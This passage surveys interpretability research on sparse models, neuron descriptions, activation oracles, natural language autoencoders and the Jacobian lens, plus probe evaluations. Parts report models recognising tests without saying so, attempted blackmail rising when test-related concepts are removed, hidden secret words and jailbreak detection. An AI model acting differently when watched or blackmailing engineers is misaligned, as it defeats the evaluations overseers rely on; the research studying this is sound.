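They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They kept the dense model fixed and trained a sparse model to match it, along with a "bridge" between the two before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids, which switch from one model to the other partway through, for matching the dense model's output.

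In a four-layer pair, the researchers found a channel in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark. When they changed its value from double to single and passed the change through the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quote. A similar edit to the representation of whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary. A bridge brings back some of the problems of a learned dictionary, since it is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's residual activations. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow subjects such as deception or refusal, which would take much less compute than explaining everything a model does.

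*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of circuits. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

### Limiting active neurons

The Sparse Transformer that Korznikov and colleagues built to test transcoders has ordinary dense weights, but only eight neurons in each MLP can be active on a token. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of 100 of the model's neurons, then used them to tell text that activated a neuron from text that did not. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons from a dense model with the same prediction loss and 66.7% for those from a dense model with the same number of neurons. The sparsity therefore seems to matter more than the extra width. Small groups of neurons were also enough to reproduce individual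 predictions. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons gave the expected next token at least 95% of its original probability, with a median of 12 neurons.

This kind of sparsity may be less costly. Across 35 small models, the loss was roughly

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons in each MLP relative to the width of the residual stream, and K is the number allowed to be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 therefore requires an MLP about 8^0.4, or 2.3, times as wide to keep the same loss. But the formula may not hold for models much larger than these.

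Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to create superposition deliberately, by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse layer of 8,192. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what a typical dense neuron represented. One dense neuron combined signals for body parts, verbs after "they", the word "again" and expressions of time. This shows that compression can force unrelated features from real text into one neuron, but not that ordinary training does the same, because the dense layer was trained to copy features that were already separate rather than to predict text.

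### The case against superposition

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the networks that made the idea popular. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They believed the network had run out of room and was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He considers the circuit an ordinary case of a network building features out of other features, and he knows of no other published circuit that fits the original account.

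He also has a new explanation for the well-known neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, he thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that both have.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron first responds to one pattern and comes to respond to related ones as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think them unrelated. Under superposition, the grouping of concepts in a neuron is almost arbitrary, so a researcher can infer little about one concept from another. If Cammarata is right, concepts that share a neuron are usually related.

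His most direct evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, but the same model size and training data, he found that 99% to 100% were. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the small versions covered broad categories, such as cars in general, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car. Superposition would instead predict that neurons in the small versions combine unrelated things.

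An image model may not be a good guide to language models, and Cammarata's evidence for language models is less complete. A neuron in a modern language model can output a positive or a negative number, and he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He credits the change to better tools and more modern models.

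Even if these figures are right, they do not rule out every form of superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that researchers often treat superposition and polysemantic neurons as the same thing. But a model can have readable neurons and still have overlapping directions elsewhere. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, but its residual stream holds only 4,096 numbers per token, so the directions in which its neurons write must overlap even if every neuron has a single function. Cammarata's evidence bears mainly on whether neurons are good units to study.

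### Modes of a neuron

The following month, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published a technical study, with Cammarata as a co-author. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer contains many small MLPs called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. A neuron in this model computes

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

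where x is the vector entering the MLP, g and u are learned vectors, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The neuron then adds a times a fixed vector to the layer's output. The second factor can be negative, which is why a neuron has two poles.

They first asked how many neurons matter on a given token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero on every token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They conclude that neurons have most of their influence when strongly active, roughly in the top and bottom 3% of each neuron's range, and concentrate on explaining those activations.

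A small increase in loss can correspond to a large drop in ability, so a rise of 2.9% may matter more than it sounds. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, raising the loss by about 5% was equivalent to losing almost three-quarters of the training compute, though the models are too different for the same conversion to apply here.

Next, Tigges and colleagues took each strong activation of a neuron and traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. They call this the neuron's subcircuit for that input. They then clustered similar subcircuits into "modes", each representing one computational role. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for the great majority of their causal effect, and the rest had only a few.

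Grouping activations by their role can make a neuron look much simpler than grouping them by subject. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron that promotes the word "John" both when the answer is the writer of the fourth Gospel and when it is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The subjects are unrelated, but the neuron contributes the same thing to each answer. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention John.

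Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is an easier standard to meet than contributing only one concept overall, since a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions. The right standard depends on what the neuron is used for. The John neuron has a clear effect on the output, but it would be a poor detector of text about hacking.

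### Descriptions written by agents

Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to run experiments on individual neurons and write a short description of each. They then tested whether a language model could use the descriptions to predict what the neurons do.

For detection, a judge model read a neuron's description and decided whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was 95% accurate at telling activating passages from random text. Random text is an easy comparison, because a description that is much too broad can still exclude it. For example, describing the Colorado neuron as "places in America" would probably do well. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would be a harder test, and closer to the near misses that Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend for SAE latents.

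In simulation, a more demanding test, the judge predicts the neuron's value on each token, and the researchers put the predicted values into the model in place of the real ones. Ablating the neuron raises the model's loss, and the score is the share of the repairable increase that the predicted values remove. The descriptions scored 73%. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, of which at most 0.008 could be repaired, this score would mean repairing about 0.006. The result applies only to strong activations, but for those it shows that a description can capture much of what the rest of the model gets from the neuron.

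Finally, a model used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions must therefore identify something that activates the neurons, though they could miss other things that do.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. The LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, reporting the share of each model's neurons needed on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% and the smallest needed 37.9%, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons.

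| Dense model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These are large numbers for anyone trying to explain a whole prediction. By comparison, Zhuo and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder used 360 latents per token on Qwen3-8B, although its reconstructions were incomplete. Explaining one aspect of an answer may take far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and used the neurons to trace circuits.

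The 92.2% figure also leaves out Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues did not ablate. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons, the percentage of neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the percentage needed to 12%, so the model is still sparse, though less than the 92.2% figure implies.

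The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router sends them, so their strongest activations can fall on a few kinds of token simply because they receive few kinds. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has reported this check for Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on which token is being routed.

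### What counts as one job

Cammarata acknowledges that his 90% estimate depends on where he sets the threshold for weak activations and on what he counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He counts these as related, but a stricter rater could count several functions. When he looked closely at the neuron's apparently unrelated functions, it was often detecting that the word "boat" came next, which his tool had missed because it considered only the preceding text. In small samples of neurons that he examined in more depth, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations.

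When people dispute the exact number, he replies that it matters less than why several things share a neuron. That is reasonable, but it makes his claim harder to test, because a determined reader can find a connection between almost any two things. One check would be to show raters pairs of passages that activate the same neuron and pairs that activate different neurons, without telling them which is which, and compare how often they see a connection in each. The inneratom-ai team plans a labelling study of the 90% claim.

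Ignoring weak activations is a particular concern for safety. The 2.9% figure is an average, and a behaviour that occurs on one token in a million could depend entirely on weak activations without noticeably changing that average. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire publications, argues that the choice of prompts matters because people want interpretability to explain, and ideally anticipate, harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Neuron descriptions that are good on ordinary text may not help much in such situations.

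Other researchers doubt that the findings change the field's prospects much. *Media Monitor* lists several responses to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. They could be a serious obstacle, because a researcher might understand every neuron in a circuit and still not understand what the neurons compute together.

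Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells interpretability products. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported on talks between OpenAI and Goodfire. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to want outside replication, which is possible because the Qwen models are open. Support from Shone and Dunlap is not fully independent, because Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, but Arora and colleagues had made their case for neurons months before Cammarata's essay.

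Neurons could also be useful even if many of them serve several functions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by their descriptions and effects on the output, without training anything new. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

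## Translating activations into words

Researchers who study neurons, latents or pieces of weight matrices end up with a list of units that somebody has to label. They can instead train a language model to read a whole activation and describe it in sentences. The model can mention anything it has words for, rather than choosing from a fixed dictionary. But it can also write fluent sentences about things that aren't in the activation, so researchers need a way to tell which statements to believe.

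### Asking questions about an activation

In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues introduced activation oracles, which are language models that take an activation in their prompt and answer questions about it, such as what language the original text was in. Researchers train them on questions with known answers. In one training example, from a dataset by Pan and colleagues, a user asks a chat model to make up a paradox about quantum mechanics. The oracle receives an activation from the conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions the paradox. Oracles do better if they are first trained on a simpler task, such as reproducing the text that came before the activation.

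Nobody has known correct answers to questions about a model's hidden motives, so an oracle has to generalise from easier questions. The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle about a response on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation involving memorable brand names.

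Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, measured how often systems that translate activations into words invent details. They took activations from Llama 3.1 8B as it read 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, and asked the systems for details such as the patient's name. An activation oracle and two similar systems gave a made-up name 87% to 99% of the time, and the right name at most 9% of the time.

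The paper's own method, AVPO, splits the task between two models. The first tries to reconstruct the original text from the activation without seeing the question, and the second answers using only that reconstruction. AVPO made up a name 10% of the time and gave the right one 3% of the time, so it mostly avoided errors by leaving names out. It also did worse on the patient's sex, scoring 70%, no better than a model with no information, while the other systems scored at least 99%. Researchers can inspect the reconstructed text, which is an advantage. But AVPO learns to recover the model's input, and an auditor usually has that text already and wants to know how the model interpreted it.

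### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, needs neither questions nor known answers. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training works as follows:

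1. Run the model on a large amount of text, collect activations from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through, and scale each to length one.
2. Give both copies a supervised warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each passage up to the chosen token and lists the features a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list.
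3. Put a new activation h into the verbaliser's prompt, in place of one token's vector, and sample several descriptions.
4. Have the reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, turn each description z into a vector AR(z).
5. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser favour descriptions with a small reconstruction error, and train the reconstructor directly to reduce that error.

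Steps 3 to 5 repeat with new activations. The loss is the average squared error over activations and sampled descriptions:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Researchers report it as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start alone typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

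This loss doesn't require readable text. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from its writing style prevent this. To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

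NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

### Editing a rhyme

Attribution graphs had already suggested that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes picks a rhyme before it starts a line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same behavior in Claude Opus 4.6, using a couplet whose first line is about a man who sees a carrot and ends with "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the second line with "rabbit".

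To test whether the description had picked up a real plan, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted the original result from the edited one to get a vector Δ, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

The constant α sets the strength of the edit. When it was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where earlier research had located the plan.

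Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the vector may just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asks for an odd number, but the system prompt contains a line of code that rewards even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token of that code. Steering with the difference produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. This is better evidence that the description reflected something the model uses to choose its answer, but the original behaviour was fragile and did not reproduce on Anthropic's public API.

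### Tracing a fault to the training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it and rarely mentioned any other foreign language.

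The model seemed to give undue weight to the idea that the user's first language wasn't really English. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they later found such examples. The NLA helped by indicating what to look for. An activation oracle might have confirmed the idea, but only if someone had thought to ask about the user's native language.

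NLAs also suggest that models recognise tests more often than their outputs show. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations contained signs of test recognition on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model's outputs never expressed any suspicion. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rates or left them unchanged.

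These rates are useful for comparing tests but are not probabilities. The researchers counted a transcript if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to a test. In a scenario where the model can blackmail an engineer, this method detected less awareness of being tested than the model expressed openly, apparently because few of the 50 tokens fell near the relevant sentences.

### Invented details

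NLA descriptions often contain false statements, which researchers call confabulations. One description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, an NLA might identify the subject correctly but name a king or a book that the passage doesn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

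A description can rebuild an activation well even if it contains false claims. If the reconstructor produces nearly the same vector for the names of several Joseon kings, the verbaliser can name the wrong king with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and that among false claims, deleting related ones harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones. But the pattern was too noisy to identify individual errors. The researchers put more trust in broad themes than in specific details, and in claims that recur across several tokens.

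Claims about what the model is doing with a text are much harder to check than claims about the text itself, which anyone can check by reading it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the example of a description in which an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, the verbaliser could replace the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and its score would fall only if the new wording changed the reconstruction.

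Šekrst and Geld apply the same reasoning to the evidence that a model believes it is being tested. More realistic prompts should weaken such a belief, but they should also weaken a representation of benchmark formatting or of artificial text in general. The experiments show that something in the activations tracks how realistic the prompt is, but not that it is a belief. They add that independent checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour and hardest for hidden goals and deception, which are the main reasons for wanting such a tool.

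Their argument about the reconstruction score is convincing, but it doesn't rule out other evidence. They suggest editing a doubtful claim and measuring whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as expected if the claim is true, as in the reward experiment. That would test the claim's practical consequences even if people still disagreed about whether to call the underlying state a belief.

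### Better reconstruction, worse descriptions

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing tested whether better reconstruction brings more useful descriptions, using NLAs trained on Qwen3-8B and tasks that resemble parts of an audit. In one task, Qwen had to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. It did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the document itself for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. NLAs can therefore bring out information that a model has but doesn't use when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so using a stronger model might remove the need for an NLA on tasks like these.

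Every score improved during the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the descriptions became worse at indicating a book's period and at naming a plausible method behind Qwen's answer to a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser may drop information useful to an auditor in favour of details that help more with reconstruction.

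A description can help reconstruction without explaining much by quoting the text. An experimental NLA that read activations from 12 consecutive tokens copied runs of 11.2 tokens on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the original text, and no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA. A fairly high FVE can therefore come largely from repeating what the model has just read.

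Bazzani and Mossing improved most of their scores by giving the verbaliser both activations from 28 layers and a learned summary of earlier tokens. They also had Claude Opus 4.8 reward accurate claims during a final 50 rounds of training, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. None of the changes helped much with judging whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They think the activation may contain little information about what the model would have answered without the hint.

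To reduce the work of reading long transcripts, researchers also tried describing the average of many activations. This helped reveal invented facts that ran over several tokens, but stopped helping once the average extended past the invented passage. It worked badly for a secret word that showed up mainly at the start of the response. Turn-averaged SAEs have the same weakness.

### Describing a difference

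An NLA can also describe vectors that never occurred in the model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this with word analogies in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. For example, they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and checked whether the description mentioned "queen". Across about 30,000 combinations and four open models, the descriptions named the right word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. In cases where descriptions of the third word alone never mentioned the answer, descriptions of the combined vector still did so 77% to 82% of the time.

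The same subtraction can compare a fine-tuned model with its original, as crosscoders also do. The NLAs worked on lightly fine-tuned models without retraining, and their accuracy dropped noticeably only for the largest. For most models trained to hide a secret word, the NLA's description of the difference revealed the word. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to generate any text. NLAs detected emergent misalignment less well than the best existing methods, but better than a method that used only the models' outputs.

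### The Jacobian lens

Oracles and NLAs can invent things partly because their reader is a full language model, which can make inferences beyond the activation. A fixed linear map has much less room to do this. The logit lens, the oldest method that uses such a map, multiplies an intermediate activation by the matrix the model normally uses after its last layer to score each word in its vocabulary. It works reasonably well in late layers but less well in earlier ones, where the model may represent the same concept along a different direction.

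In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They use gradients to calculate how a small change to the activation at layer l and token t would change the model's final vector at that token and every later one. The J-lens averages the resulting Jacobians over tokens and 1,000 prompts:

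J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t], for t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, researchers apply this average and then the model's usual final steps:

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

Here norm is the model's normal rescaling and W_U is the matrix that scores the vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular context. Suppose one direction raises the score for "spider" by 2 in each of two contexts, while another raises it by 3 in the first context and lowers it by 3 in the second. The averages are 2 and 0, so only the first direction contributes to the reading for "spider".

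Each vocabulary word has a direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. The researchers define the J-space as the set of all sums of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the activation's variance. They argue that it still works as a small shared workspace, holding concepts that the model can report and use in many kinds of reasoning.

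### Swapping concepts

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that swap two words within an activation. The researchers measure how strongly the activation points along each word's J-lens vector, then exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that required a similar unspoken step, swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

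The vector for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. The animal swap took effect in earlier layers than the answer swap, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it computes the number of legs.

They then tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. For each unspoken concept, they built a vector without using the J-lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the concept. They split this vector into a J-space part, with about 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. On 90 prompts, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers also prevented the remainder from changing the J-space in later layers, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. This is strong evidence that, for questions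 of this kind, a small part of the activation has most of the effect on the answer.

Other tasks seem to bypass the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another experiment, they removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores for sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely changed. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

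The J-space also seems to hold few unrelated things at once. As the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of the words read so far at any time, even when the researchers counted all the middle layers together. It could hold many more words when they were related, apparently because they stood for a shared category.

One experiment bears on Šekrst and Geld's doubts about whether a representation of testing is a belief. In the blackmail scenario, the researchers removed J-lens vectors for 28 words and fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", from Sonnet 4.5's activations. The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. Attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs, though the model still refused in most runs. Whatever these vectors represent, they affect the model's behavior, and that effect is what a tester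 most needs to know about.

### What the lens misses

The J-lens is easiest to use for concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers and mainly show the next word in the last few. When the researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in a range of questions, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, and doubling the strength raised this to 101. Swaps between number words failed especially often. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens may have the wrong directions for them.

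*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* treats the J-space as only an approximation of whatever space the model really uses for such reasoning. The review concludes that the method has found something significant, but that it's easy to read too much into explanations devised after the results. A LessWrong post, *J-Lens*, reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2. This is weak evidence against the J-lens, because the lens was fitted on at most 150 sequences and GPT-2 is far smaller than the Claude models.

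Later versions are designed to reduce the noise. *R-lens* changes how the gradient calculation passes backwards through the layers, so that errors build up less, and gives clearer readings in early layers. In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, which adopts this change and also changes how the Jacobians are averaged. The original J-lens gives every token position equal weight, including some with very noisy gradients. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the clusters that give poor readings. It also filters out spurious words. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

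The J++ lens is still one linear map per layer, so it can replace the J-lens without other changes. A better map should help with concepts that the J-lens reads poorly, but not with processing that doesn't pass through the J-space. The researchers who introduced the J-lens acknowledge that such processing could include misaligned behaviour that a model has practised enough to do automatically.

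## Practical tests against simple methods and in model audits

An interpretability tool can reconstruct activations accurately and have readable units, yet be no more useful than a simpler method. Since early 2025, several teams have therefore tested these tools on tasks with an independent measure of success, such as classifying text correctly or finding a motive that researchers trained into a model. Most of these tests concern SAEs, the main tool at the time.

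### Probes with and without an SAE

Researchers had good reason to expect SAEs to improve probes. A probe on a raw activation can combine thousands of numbers in any proportion, so it can easily fit accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe that uses only a few meaningful latents can fit fewer such patterns, which should help most when the examples are scarce, mislabelled or unlike the data the probe is later used on.

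Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page. They took Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text and trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose average values differed most between the two answers. They compared this probe with logistic regression on the raw activation and with four other ordinary classifiers.

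If researchers try enough SAEs, one will beat the baseline on a given test set by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task using separate validation examples, as a practitioner would have to. They then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final score. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

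They then made the tasks harder by cutting the training sets to as few as two examples, making one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipping up to half of the training labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks with test examples unlike the training data, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. In one of these tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text, meaning it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 99% of the time. After translation into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the latent wasn't active on the French phrase.

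Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But these probes could use every token, while the baseline used only the last one. When the team gave the baseline a learned weighting over all the tokens, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a pattern throughout the project, in which promising results disappeared once the team worked hard on the baseline.

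The SAEs did help find faults in the datasets. One latent for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and it usually seemed to be right. A majority vote of three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression could also expose the problem, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

### Detecting harmful intent

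In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a safety task. The probe was meant to detect whether a user wanted something harmful, even if the request included a jailbreak (text designed to get past a model's refusals). The final test used datasets and jailbreaks not used in training. It also included harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

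A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations had an AUC of 0.999 on this test. No single SAE latent could fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. The Gemma Scope SAEs had not been trained on the model's own chat responses, so the team trained them further on conversations, which closed only about half of the gap.

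Some of the loss came from the SAEs. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on Gemma Scope reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on the new data. The SAEs had therefore discarded information that the probe needed mainly on the new data.

Because the linear probe was almost perfect, the test could show whether SAEs matched it but not whether they could do better. The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used SAE latents to clean the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, since only the harmless set contained questions. Without this discovery, the linear probe might have learned to rely on question marks too. Smith and colleagues think they could have found the problem without an SAE, given more time.

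The team could not tell why the SAE probes underperformed. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or the SAEs may have failed to learn that combination. The probes' underperformance, together with other negative results, led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

### Steering towards a chosen concept

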